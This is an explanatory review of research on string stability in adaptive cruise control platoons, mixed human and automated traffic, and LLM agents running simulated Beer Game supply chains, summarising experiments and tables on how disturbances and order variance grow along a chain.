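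The European Commission's research centre ran a more controlled test at a proving ground in Hungary in October 2019. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, report on ten cars from seven brands, including petrol, hybrid and electric models. On the first day the cars followed a robotic leader around a nearly flat circular platform at 30 or 40 km/h. The leader braked sharply and then accelerated back to its original speed. The researchers repeated this with the cars in four different orders and analysed 33 disturbances:

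- On the shortest following setting, the typical disturbance more than doubled between the second vehicle and the last.
- On the medium setting it stayed about the same size.
- On the longest setting it shrank to about half.

The second day's tests used a track with hills and bends. The leader tried to hold a constant speed, so the disturbances came from the road. In one run, where a descent turned into a climb, the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. This time the typical disturbance grew even on the longest setting. Some of that growth may not be string instability, because the slope affected every car directly as well as through the car in front. In the platoons on the longest setting, disturbances grew over the first few cars and then mostly stopped growing.

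The results for long gaps on the flat platform seem to conflict with those of Gunter and colleagues, who judged every model unstable at its longest setting. One possible reason is that at 30 km/h some of the cars in Hungary kept gaps of more than four seconds, about twice the longest that Gunter and colleagues estimated. Another is that the robot's sharp slowdown was a fairly quick disturbance, which can shrink even in an unstable platoon. The Hungarian result shows that long gaps help, but it doesn't establish that those cars would damp every kind of wave.

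Drivers can select the longest setting today, but other traffic makes it hard to use. Raju, Schakel and colleagues (2022), in *Car-Following Properties of a Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control System*, planned to test three settings with two Nissan Leafs on Dutch roads. They dropped the longest, about 2.2 seconds, after a trial run in which other cars kept moving into the gap. Shi and Li calculate that the Lincolns would need a gap of more than four seconds to be string stable. They suggest that manufacturers choose short gaps because buyers notice when a car follows far behind, while the amplification is only obvious across a line of cars.

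Ciuffo and colleagues also tested platoons in which one or two cars in the middle used the longest gap setting and the rest used the shortest. This had only a slight effect on stability, but the platoon used between 6 and 10 per cent less energy, and most of the saving came from the long-gap cars and those behind them. A few participants that damp disturbances can therefore help the others, even when they are too few to stabilise the whole line.

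### The comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also amplify disturbances, as the ring experiments showed. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC systems, even if unstable, might let disturbances grow more slowly than human drivers do and so bring a net benefit. They leave the comparison to later work.

Later evidence mostly goes against ACC on short settings. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* reanalyses the Hungarian data and a similar five-car test in Sweden, also from 2019. It estimates each follower's gain from the recorded speeds without fitting a model of the driver or the car, so a badly chosen model can't distort the result. The ACC cars were string unstable, whereas 87.5 per cent of the gain estimates for human drivers were below 1. The paper attributes this difference to people varying the gap they keep.

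Energy use also allows human drivers and ACC to be compared, though less directly, because a car uses more energy when it keeps speeding up and slowing down. On the hilly track in Hungary, the followers in a human-driven platoon used on average 11 to 17 per cent more energy than the leader. With ACC, they used 24 to 29 per cent more on the shortest gap setting and 2 to 22 per cent more on the longest. Human drivers therefore used less extra energy than short-gap ACC, but sometimes more than long-gap ACC.

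These human drivers may have been unusually good. In Hungary, the researchers asked them to drive neither aggressively nor passively and to close any widening gaps, and warned them by radio of danger ahead. The reanalysis's estimates for human drivers come only from the Swedish test, where the line of five cars was too short for disturbances to build up much. Those estimates also fit poorly with the 25-car experiment in Hefei, in which human drivers clearly amplified small changes of speed. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that ACC must be steadier than a person because it never gets distracted, but not to establish how the two compare in ordinary traffic.

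ACC appears steadier under some conditions. Ciuffo and colleagues found that typical accelerations and decelerations were smaller with ACC than with human drivers, but the most extreme ones, especially when braking, were larger. A short drive in calm traffic would mostly record the typical values.

### Connected cars and newer models

The instability comes from particular design choices, and engineers can avoid it. Milanés and Shladover fitted the same four Infinitis with radio links and a new controller, and shortened the time gap from 1.1 to 0.6 seconds. The overshoot disappeared in the two-car test, and the string of four followed its leader smoothly. The two-car test had again indicated how the longer string would behave.

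*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews simulations, track experiments and road tests, and finds broad agreement that connected systems are more stable than ordinary ACC. One study in the review suggests that a link to the car directly in front provides much of the benefit. But the review describes it as uncertain whether connected cruise control will be widespread in the near future.

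A recent review concludes that ordinary commercial ACC is still not string stable. It attributes this to manufacturers putting smoothness and comfort first, which makes the systems slow to respond. But the experiments on commercial systems it relies on date from 2021 or earlier, and the cars in the main tests described here were 2019 models or older. The finding is solid for that generation, because several teams reached it with different cars, tracks and methods of analysis, but applying it to cars sold between 2023 and 2026 is an extrapolation.

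A manufacturer could have improved its system since then with a shorter delay or different reaction strengths, and a buyer could not easily tell. Such an improvement may be feasible, because one car in Hungary, a Toyota RAV4, seemed to damp disturbances on both tracks and at every setting tested. Ciuffo and colleagues caution that the car's place in the line might explain this result, and say it deserves further tests.

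### Why the early forecasts were wrong

Twenty years earlier, many researchers had expected ACC to reduce congestion. Ciuffo and colleagues list several such forecasts from 2001 onwards. The boldest was Treiber and Helbing's 2001 prediction that congestion would almost disappear if only 20 per cent of vehicles had driver-assistance systems. In 2004 Davis showed in simulations that ACC could suppress moving jams. Korbmacher and colleagues also cite a simulation by Bose and Ioannou in which traffic flowed more smoothly when as few as 10 per cent of cars had ACC.

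These forecasts relied on assumptions about how an ACC car would behave, because manufacturers kept their programs secret. Treiber and Helbing, and later Davis, simulated it with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how one car follows another. Milanés and Shladover installed an improved version of that formula in one of their Infinitis. The car responded to the car ahead even more slowly than it had with the factory ACC, and the gap varied between 38 and 53 metres, compared with 30 to 35 metres before. Real sensors had introduced delays that the simulations left out.

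Measurements of real cars gave a different picture as early as 2003. Gunter and colleagues cite tests from that year in which Bareket and colleagues measured how each of three ACC cars responded, then simulated a string of them and predicted "substantial overshoots" in both speed and distance. Gunter and colleagues used the same basic method in their own tests, which began more than ten years later.

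Treiber and Helbing's forecasts were for traffic in which one car in five had ACC, whereas every follower in the platoon tests had it, so the tests don't directly contradict the forecasts. But they do undermine the assumption that each ACC car damps the disturbances it receives. Without that assumption, there is no reason to expect a 20 per cent share of such cars to remove congestion, and a larger share could make it worse.

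## One automated car among humans, and many

Commercial ACC amplifies slow changes of speed, but a car with a different program can damp them. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* describes how a single controlled car damped the waves among human drivers in a ring. The same computer-controlled car later led the eight-car platoon of Gunter and colleagues. In the ring experiment, the researchers let a stop-and-go wave form among the 21 or 22 cars and run for at least 45 seconds, then switched one car to a new way of driving.

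The controlled car ran a program called FollowerStopper, designed to hold the average speed of the traffic rather than copy the car ahead. Cars in a wave go faster than the average and then slower, so if one car holds the average, the gap in front of it opens when the car ahead speeds up and closes when that car brakes. The driver behind then follows a car moving at a steady speed. FollowerStopper departs from its chosen speed only when the gap gets short. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, it keeps to the chosen speed at gaps above 6 metres and stops at gaps below 4.5 metres.

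In one run, an observer changed the chosen speed in steps. The table starts when the wave had formed.

| What the controlled car did | Spread of all cars' speeds (standard deviation) | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking, per car per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove like the others | 3.31 m/s | 24.6 litres | 8.58 |
| Aimed for 6.5 m/s | 1.69 m/s | 18.0 litres | 3.45 |
| Aimed for 7.0 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 15.0 litres | 0.21 |
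| Aimed for 7.5 m/s | 0.64 m/s | 14.1 litres | 0.12 |
| Aimed for 8.0 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 17.7 litres | 2.50 |
| Aimed for 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 m/s | 16.7 litres | 0.31 |
| Drove like the others again | 1.44 m/s | 17.4 litres | 2.95 |

At 7.5 metres per second, the controlled car matched the traffic almost exactly, and 14 per cent more cars passed per hour than during the wave. At 8 metres per second, its target speed was faster than the traffic could go, so it kept catching up and having to brake, and a wave came back. The wave also returned when a human took over control of the car's speed at the end.

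The effect comes from how the car is driven, not from automation. In another run, a trained human driver halved the spread of speeds by trying to hold 14 and then 16 mph. The researchers also tried a program that needs no observer, because it estimates the average speed from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. This program reduced the spread by 55 per cent, although slightly fewer cars passed per hour.

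Two features of the experiment may have made the controlled car look more effective than it would be elsewhere. The researchers told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the wave themselves. The controlled car also met the same wave every lap, because the road was a ring. The researchers controlled one car in 21, or 4.8 per cent, and concluded that controlling fewer than 5 per cent of cars could smooth traffic. Three runs of seven to ten minutes on a ring can't establish that figure for a motorway.

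### Gains in a mixed line

One car can offset many in a mixed line because the total gain at each frequency is the product of the individual cars' gains. A car with a gain of 0.5 halves whatever the others pass on. Wu, Bayen and Mehta (2018) point out in *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles* that the order of the cars doesn't affect this product, as long as the disturbances are small enough for the formula to hold.

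A mixed line can have a lower worst-case gain than a line of either kind of car alone. Vehicle A, the sedan from the platoon test, is an example if we treat its two following settings as two kinds of car. On the shortest setting, its gain peaks at 1.28, for 35-second waves. On the longest setting, its gain peaks at 1.16, for waves of about 81 seconds, and the car damps 35-second waves, with a gain of 0.85.

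If the two settings alternate along a line, the average gain per car at any frequency is the square root of the product of the two gains. For the 35-second wave this is √(1.28 × 0.85), or about 1.04. This average peaks at 1.15, for waves of about 63 seconds, where the two settings have gains of 1.16 and 1.14. The table shows how much a small wave grows over 20 cars in the model that Gunter and colleagues fitted.

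| Time for one full wave | 20 cars on the shortest setting | 20 cars on the longest setting | 10 cars on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 137 times | 0.03 times | 2.2 times |
| 63 seconds | 20 times | 13 times | 16 times |
| 81 seconds | 8 times | 21 times | 13 times |

At worst, a wave grows 137-fold when every car is on the shortest setting, 21-fold when every car is on the longest and about 16-fold with the mixture. Real cars would come to a stop long before a wave grew 137-fold, so the figures are useful only for comparison. The mixture has the lowest worst-case growth because each setting is fairly weak at amplifying the waves that the other amplifies most. For a 63-second wave, however, a line with every car on the longest setting amplifies less than the mixture does.

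None of the three lines is string stable, so variety reduces the problem without removing it. Variety can also hide the problem from a tester. Suppose a car on the shortest setting drives in front of two cars on the longest. A 35-second wave leaves the group at 1.28 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 91 per cent, of its original size. A tester who used only that wave would see the group calm traffic, although every car in it is string unstable.

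### Hiding an amplifying car among humans

Human drivers can hide an amplifying car in the same way, if they damp the wave it amplifies. Whether they do is uncertain, so the next table gives results for two assumed human gains, 0.95, in line with the Swedish five-car test, and 1.03, in line with the 1958 measurements. It shows the size of a 35-second wave after 20 cars, relative to its original size, as Vehicle A on its shortest setting replaces the human drivers one by one.

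| Number of Vehicle A cars among the 20 | If each human has a gain of 0.95 | If each human has a gain of 1.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 16 |
| 20 | 137 | 137 |

If the human drivers damp the wave, it shrinks with one, two or three Vehicle A cars in the line and grows with four. The change comes when Vehicle A makes up about 17 per cent of the cars. A tester who tried three or fewer and checked only whether traffic stayed calm would approve a car that is badly unstable in a line made up only of Vehicle A cars.

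If the human drivers amplify the wave, it grows at any share of automated cars, and a tester can miss the automated cars' fault for a different reason. The wave nearly doubles with no automated cars in the line, so a tester who sees it grow 2.2 times with one could easily blame the humans.

Comparing the trial with an all-human line would reveal the fault. In the left-hand column, the first Vehicle A multiplies the final wave by 1.346, from 0.36 to about 0.48. Multiplying 0.36 by 1.346 twenty times gives the 137 in the last row. A trial with one automated car can therefore predict the homogeneous line, but only if the tester also measures an all-human line, uses the right wave, and knows that the effects multiply. Human drivers vary so much from run to run that measuring the difference between 0.36 and 0.48 would take many repetitions. Measuring the one car's gain directly is much easier.

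### How many damping cars are enough

Wu and colleagues asked how few well-designed automated cars could stabilise human traffic. If R is the gain of the automated car and H the gain of a human driver, one automated car can offset n humans when R × Hⁿ is at most 1, so n can be at most −log R / log H. They calculated this limit for every frequency that humans amplify, took the smallest value, and chose the automated car's settings to make that value as large as possible.

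They also limit how far the automated car's gap may vary, because a car needs road space to damp a wave. If the car holds a steady speed while the speed of the car ahead varies over a range of 6 mph in a 35-second wave, its gap changes by about 7.5 metres each way. If humans further ahead have already amplified the variation to 30 mph, the gap has to change by 37 metres each way. On a road with several lanes, other drivers would move into a gap that large.

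Wu and colleagues modelled human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model and found that one automated car could stabilise up to 16 of them in any traffic conditions, which is one car in 17, or 6 per cent. Shares below 3 per cent still made steady flow stable in some conditions where it would otherwise have been unstable.

The 6 per cent threshold depends heavily on how human drivers behave. Suppose an automated car shrinks a wave to a third of its size. If each human enlarges the wave by 7 per cent, the car can offset 16 of them, because 1.07 multiplied by itself 16 times is just under 3. If each human enlarges it by 3 per cent, the car can offset 37, and only 2.6 per cent of cars need to be automated. If each enlarges it by 20 per cent, the car can offset only six, and the required share is 14 per cent.

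Wu and colleagues assume that all human drivers are identical and react without delay. The second assumption is hard to defend, because reaction time is a main cause of instability in the simplest models of human driving. Li, Chen and colleagues drop both assumptions in *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions* (2020) and find that one automated car can then stabilise fewer human drivers.

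The threshold also depends on an unusual automated car. Wu and colleagues' best controller ignores the gap to the car ahead and responds only to speeds. With their settings, if the car ahead slows by 3 metres per second and stays at the lower speed, the automated car slows by only about 1 metre per second and keeps getting closer until something else makes it brake. They call this unreasonable and suggest requiring at least some response to the gap. But a car that keeps a gap must eventually match any lasting change in the speed ahead. Its gain therefore approaches 1 for very slow waves, so it can do little to offset human drivers who amplify them.

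Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, require their automated cars to respond to the gap, and find higher thresholds. On a simulated ring with 24 identical human drivers, four automated cars are needed, or 14 per cent of the total. If the drivers' characteristics vary by up to 15 per cent, five are needed, or 17 per cent. They also use different settings for the human drivers, so the difference from 6 per cent can't be attributed to any one assumption.

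A ring that just reaches the threshold may also be easy to disrupt. In another of Bahavarnia and Taha's simulations, one automated car is enough to stabilise traffic with 12 human drivers. But compared with a ring that has three automated cars, the one-car ring strays 28 per cent further from steady flow after a disturbance, and a 92 per cent smaller change in the cars' behaviour can make it unstable. Traffic engineers who aim for the minimum share of automated cars would be relying on human drivers to behave almost exactly as the model assumes.

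### Simulations at rising shares

*An anisotropic traffic flow model with look-ahead effect for mixed autonomy traffic* (Hui and Zhang, 2024) simulates traffic as a fluid, without tracking each car. Automated cars respond to the average density of traffic over the next 100 metres, while human drivers respond only to the density where they are. On a one-kilometre ring, making 10 per cent of the cars automated does not stabilise the traffic, making 20 per cent automated reduces the waves, and making 40 per cent automated helps the traffic settle faster. Spreading the automated cars evenly works only slightly better than bunching them together.

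In *Stabilizing Traffic via Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Di and colleagues (2019) treat automated cars as rational planners that anticipate how traffic will develop. They represent human drivers with a model chosen because it can produce instability. They find that traffic made up only of automated cars is always stable, and that adding automated cars to human traffic helps stabilise it.

In both models, the automated cars are steady by design and the human drivers are not, so it is unsurprising that more automation helps. The simulations help show how many steady cars traffic might need, but they don't apply to a car like Vehicle A, whose gain is above 1.

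Simulations that represent ACC in other ways disagree about the effect of a larger share of ACC cars. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reviews about twenty of them. Kesting and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model for both ACC and human-driven cars, and congestion disappeared when 25 per cent of cars had ACC. VanderWerf and colleagues used a simple ACC controller and a more detailed model of human drivers. They found that ACC made little difference to highway capacity, and that a share above 60 per cent reduced capacity. In a simulation by Jerath and Brennan, ACC could increase traffic flow or cause congestion, depending on the circumstances.

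These studies measure different things, and traffic can be less stable even when the road carries more cars. Their results also depend heavily on the model. Zheng and colleagues note that most of the studies model human drivers as always reacting in the same way, and that many leave out the machinery that turns a command into braking or acceleration. Milanés and Shladover had found that this machinery matters when they installed the Intelligent Driver Model in a real car.

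### When human drivers hide a good controller

Zheng and colleagues used real cars to test the effect of the share of automated cars. A leader drove at constant speed, followed by six automated cars spread evenly among different numbers of human drivers. The researchers could program the automated cars, which kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds. If the platoon sizes include the leader, the shares of automated cars among the followers were as follows.

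| Platoon size | Automated share of followers | Growth of speed variations along the platoon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | Slight |
| 10 | 67% | Still much reduced by the automated cars |
| 13 | 50% | No significant effect of the automated cars |
| 20 | 32% | No significant effect of the automated cars |

The six cars used the same gap policy in every platoon. A tester who saw only the 20-car platoon would conclude that the program was useless, although a platoon with no human followers was almost steady. This mistake is the opposite of passing Vehicle A, because here the behavior of the human drivers in the mixed test makes a good controller look bad.

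Multiplying gains explains part of this result, since more human drivers give a wave more chances to grow. But the experiment in Hefei suggested that human drivers also create new disturbances. On a straight road, an automated car can damp only the disturbances that reach it from ahead. A wave started by a driver behind it travels backwards and never reaches it. On a ring, that wave would come round to the automated car, which may be why one automated car in 21 was enough in Arizona while six among 19 followers had no significant effect here.

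The two experiments also used different programs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Zheng and colleagues changed the share of automated cars by adding human drivers, so a lower share always came with a longer platoon. The drawback of the automated cars was clearer. They drove steadily but kept long gaps, so as their share fell, the platoon became denser and more cars passed per hour.

A highway experiment in Tennessee tested cars meant to damp traffic oscillations among drivers who had no instructions from researchers. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that a research consortium sent 100 partly automated cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville during five morning rush hours in November 2022. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car driving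 differently in one of the four lanes reduced the oscillations over time and the differences in speed between vehicles.

This is good evidence that the damping seen in Arizona was not caused only by the ring or the drivers' instructions. It is weaker evidence of the effect's size, because nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the controlled car. The highway carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so even 100 cars are a small share of its traffic. The result also concerns a car that researchers designed to smooth traffic, not the ACC that manufacturers sell.

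### A stable platoon in unstable traffic

A car can also pass the platoon test and still disrupt traffic among human drivers. Kerner (2020), in *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, simulates a single-lane road where other cars join from a slip road. All the ACC cars in the simulations are string stable in a platoon of their own. Over a wide range of settings, they still make free-flowing traffic more likely to break down at the junction, and they reduce how much traffic the road can carry.

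In Kerner's theory, busy traffic near a junction can absorb small disturbances, but a disturbance above a critical size causes a breakdown. An ordinary ACC car aims for one particular gap and can cause a large change in speed near the junction. Kerner also simulates an ACC car that tolerates a range of gaps. That car usually has no effect on traffic and sometimes improves it.

These results depend on a disputed account of human driving. Kerner himself describes it as incompatible with all earlier theories of traffic flow. The Hefei experiment gives it some independent support, because drivers there let their gaps change considerably while their speed stayed the same. If Kerner is right, testers need to try an ACC car among human drivers at a junction as well as in a line of identical ACC cars.

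Human drivers may also change how they drive as automated cars become more common, though most simulations of mixed traffic assume they won't. In two-car tests by Zhao and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues describe, a driver's response to an automated car ahead depended on how much the driver trusted it. A gain measured among drivers who rarely meet such cars may therefore be wrong for a road where half the cars are automated.

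## Language-model agents running a supply chain

In a supply chain, as in a platoon of vehicles, each participant reacts mainly to its neighbours. Researchers have begun to put LLM agents in charge of simulated supply chains, usually with the same model at every firm. These experiments are the closest equivalent to a platoon test for language models. Tests of a single LLM agent among people, which are needed for comparison, are harder to find.

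### The Beer Game

Most of these experiments use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills what orders they can and decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, while the factory decides how many to brew. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week. Unfilled orders carry over as a backlog, which costs $1 per case each week. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive.

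In the usual version of the beer game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. This change sets off swings in orders that grow from the retailer back to the factory, which is called the bullwhip effect. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the effect appears even without a lasting change in demand. They told 11 teams of students that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely, and gave every team the same sequence of purchases. Orders still became more variable towards the factory.

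One reason is that players lose track of beer they have already ordered. Paine (2022), in *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction*, simulates human players with a formula that John Sterman developed from an experiment in 1989. Leaving out random variation, it is:

order = expected demand + α(target stock − stock in hand − β × stock on the way)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The constant α is the share of a shortfall the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of incoming beer the player takes into account. Sterman's average player had an α of 0.26 and a β of 0.34.

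Suppose a player is 10 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and the player tries to make up the whole shortfall every week. A player who counts all the beer on the way orders 10 extra cases once, but one who counts only 34 per cent of it orders 10 extra cases, then 6.6, 4.4 and 2.9, nearly 24 in total before the first of them arrive. The supplier sees a surge in orders, runs short and makes the same mistake. Real players make up only about a quarter of a shortfall each week, so their excess orders are smaller and build up more slowly.

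### Where the match with a platoon ends

Delayed overreaction causes both the bullwhip effect and stop-and-go traffic. *Modeling Supply Networks and Business Cycles as Unstable Transport Phenomena* (2003) shows that, for small disturbances, a simple supply chain follows essentially the same equations as a standard model of cars in a line. But *Production, Supply, and Traffic Systems* (2004) cautions that the two share a mathematical structure but not its interpretation, and that real supply networks often branch.

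A time gap makes a platoon more stable because a car's target distance shrinks as traffic slows, but the comparable habit in a supply chain, aiming to stock a certain number of weeks' sales, makes swings in orders larger. Suppose a firm aims for four weeks' sales, counting beer on the way, and its customer's weekly order rises from 10 cases to 12. If the firm expects the increase to last, it orders 12 cases to replace what it sells and another 8 to raise its stock from 40 to 48, so its order to its supplier doubles from 10 cases to 20. With a fixed target of 40, the firm would have ordered only 12.

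Backlogs also let disturbances travel in both directions. A car that brakes affects the cars behind it, whereas a distributor that runs out of beer affects both the factory, through its orders, and the wholesaler, through late deliveries. The rule that gains multiply along a line therefore holds only while every firm has enough stock.

The third difference is randomness. A cruise-control program always responds the same way to the same situation, but an LLM facing identical situations can order 8 cases in one run and 20 in another.

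### Thirty runs with the same customers

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, measured how much this randomness matters. They put the same model in charge of all four firms and ran a 25-week game 30 times. Customer demand, instructions and starting stock were identical in every run.

| Model at all four firms | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
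|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

The paper's best-known result is that AI agents cut costs by up to 80 per cent compared with student teams. The figure comes from a shorter, 20-week game, in which costs averaged 652 for the best AI set-up and 3,207 for eleven student teams. The agents in that set-up had a spending limit and could all see what customers were buying. Without either aid, the same model's costs averaged 728, still 77 per cent below the students'. The paper's text gives the model as Qwen-3 4B, but its results table gives Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

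Comparing averages overstates the agents' advantage because a few student teams did very badly. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920, but four of the remaining eleven spent more than 4,700. The median team spent 1,735, and the best AI set-up spent about 62 per cent less. The best student team spent 695.5, only slightly more than the agents.

The low average costs hid how erratic the orders were. In Long and colleagues' plots of the Qwen-3 4B chain, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. Each firm's orders also varied more between runs as time went on, because an unusual order changes the stock from which later decisions start. Changes in demand did not cause this pattern, since it remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. A tester who watched only the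 retailer would have thought the agent was steady, even though the same model was placing the factory's erratic orders.

To measure this growth, Long and colleagues take the orders that one firm places in a given week across all the runs, and calculate their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They then divide it by the variance of the orders from that firm's customer in the same week:

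Ψ = variance of the firm's orders across runs ÷ variance of its customer's orders across runs

If Ψ is above 1, decisions become less consistent from one firm to the next. Multiplying the ratios gives the total growth in variance along the chain. For example, if the variances from retailer to factory were 1, 4, 12 and 24, the ratios would be 4, 3 and 2, and their product would be 24. The retailer has no ratio in these experiments because its customers behave identically in every run, so the ratio would require dividing by a variance of zero. Long and colleagues plot the spread of orders but give no measured values of Ψ or the product.

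Unlike the gain of a car, Ψ can exceed 1 even when no firm amplifies the orders it receives. Suppose every firm passes on its orders without amplifying them but adds its own randomness, with a variance of 1. The variances along the chain are then 1, 2, 3 and 4, so every Ψ is above 1. A high Ψ can therefore mean that firms amplify their neighbours' mistakes, make new ones, or both. The same difficulty arose with the human drivers in the Hefei experiment.

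### Why majority votes did not help

A common remedy for random answers is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the orders still varied widely between runs. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

Part of their explanation is that a chain can turn small random differences into large ones. They prove this for a simplified chain in which delivery times are fixed and orders can be negative. Each firm aims for θ weeks' worth of expected sales and gives the latest order a weight of λ in its forecast. If customers' purchases vary independently from week to week, the variance of orders grows on average by at least this factor at each firm:

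Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

When θ is 4 and λ is 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If customer demand is constant but each firm's target stock varies at random with a standard deviation of one case, the standard deviation of orders is 1.4 cases for the retailer and at least 10 for the factory.

In this model, however, if voting cut the random variation in each firm's target to a tenth, the variation in the factory's orders would also fall to a tenth. The orders showed no comparable drop, so voting probably did little to make individual decisions more consistent.

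Long and colleagues blame the model's underlying approach, which overreacts to backlogs and neglects beer that has been ordered but not yet delivered. This can't be the whole explanation, because a bad rule applied consistently would produce the same bad result in every run. The model's answers are probably also split between very different order sizes. If half its answers are 8 cases and half are 20, a vote over 100 answers gives 8 in about half the runs and 20 in the others, so the result varies as much as a single answer would.

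### Training and spending limits

Further training worked much better. Long and colleagues simulated groups of games with random customer demand and Qwen-3 4B running every firm, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to favour decisions that led to lower costs. A single model learned from the results at all four firms, and each firm then ran its own copy. In the usual game, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and variation between runs fell from 26 to 13 per cent of the average. The highest cost in 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353.

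When each firm had a separate model trained on that firm's own costs, extreme orders remained and the chain cost more than it had with the untrained model. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents need to learn from costs across the whole chain. But the successful version they report also scored each decision by the later costs of the firm that made it. The clearer difference is that the successful version trained one model on all four positions, in games where copies of that model ran the other firms.

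Long and colleagues made the orders steadier without any training by capping each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand. For the untrained Qwen-3 4B, the cap reduced the average cost by 22 per cent and the highest cost by 45 per cent, and variation between runs fell from 26 to 12 per cent. The cap prevents a firm that has run short from sending a huge order up the chain. Setting it requires a reasonable estimate of demand in advance, because a cap that is too tight would stop the agents from responding to a real increase.

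### The same game, rerun

A small pilot study shows how badly this randomness can mislead a tester. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapts another classroom game into a supply chain with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Unlike in the Beer Game, customers don't wait for unfilled orders, so a shortage means a lost sale. Three small models each ran all four firms in 12-period games. Each model played the same three sequences of customer demand twice, once in normal conditions and once with a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

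Amar divided the variance of each firm's orders by the variance of customer demand. Without the fire, this ratio averaged between 7 and 18 at the retailer, depending on the model, and between 13 and 130 at the supplier. A script that passed on the orders it received had ratios of 1.0 and 0.7. A textbook rule that kept adjusting its target stock had ratios of 5.8 and 41, so amplification isn't unique to language models.

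Much of the LLM agents' variation came from ordering in bursts. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The game has no delivery charge or other fixed cost that would justify ordering this way.

Some of the early results were errors caused by the software, which recorded an order of zero when a model failed to return an answer. This made the agents look more erratic. It affected 22 of the 288 decisions by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the first round. Amar fixed most of these failures and reran the games for two of the models. GPT-6 Luna had no failed answers in either round of the games with the fire, so the differences below come only from its own randomness.

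| Customer demand | Retailer, first and second run | Factory, first and second run | Supplier, first and second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 11.0 and 13.6 | 88.6 and 132.6 | 8.0 and 134.2 |
| Sequence 2 | 6.3 and 8.5 | 6.9 and 113.4 | 6.6 and 94.2 |
| Sequence 3 | 14.2 and 14.3 | 83.1 and 52.2 | 94.2 and 28.0 |

The supplier's ratio changed 17-fold between two runs of the same game, while the retailer's never changed by more than about a third. Long and colleagues found the same pattern in a different game with a different model. This variation also undermines any conclusion about the fire, which appeared to make the factory's swings about six times as large in the second round but to make no difference in the first.

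Amar found that two results held up in the rerun. Both models amplified demand more than the script that passed orders on did, and at every firm DeepSeek amplified it more than the textbook rule did. Claims about how a particular model handles a particular disruption would need many more runs.

### Are the agents steadier than people?

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It used the Croson and Donohue version of the game, with random demand between 0 and 8 cases. Each team of LLM agents played 32 games of 20 weeks, and the paper compared the variance of their orders with results from two groups of human teams in an earlier study.

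| Players at all four firms | Mean variance of orders | Median variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| People, first group | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, second group | 1,148 | 31 |

The LLM teams still showed the bullwhip effect, but they were far steadier than people when compared by means. Most of that advantage disappears in the medians, where the two older models are close to the first human group, because a few extreme results produced the huge human means. LLM teams therefore seem to avoid the worst human failures, but their typical performance is only moderately steadier.

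The student results that Long and colleagues publish agree with this. Six teams finished the 25-week game with ordinary results, and the standard deviation of their costs was about 90 per cent of the average, compared with 26 to 52 per cent for the LLM chains. The student figure includes differences between people as well as randomness, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The two studies don't conflict, because a chain of LLM agents can be steadier than a group of human teams and still be too erratic for a business to rely on.

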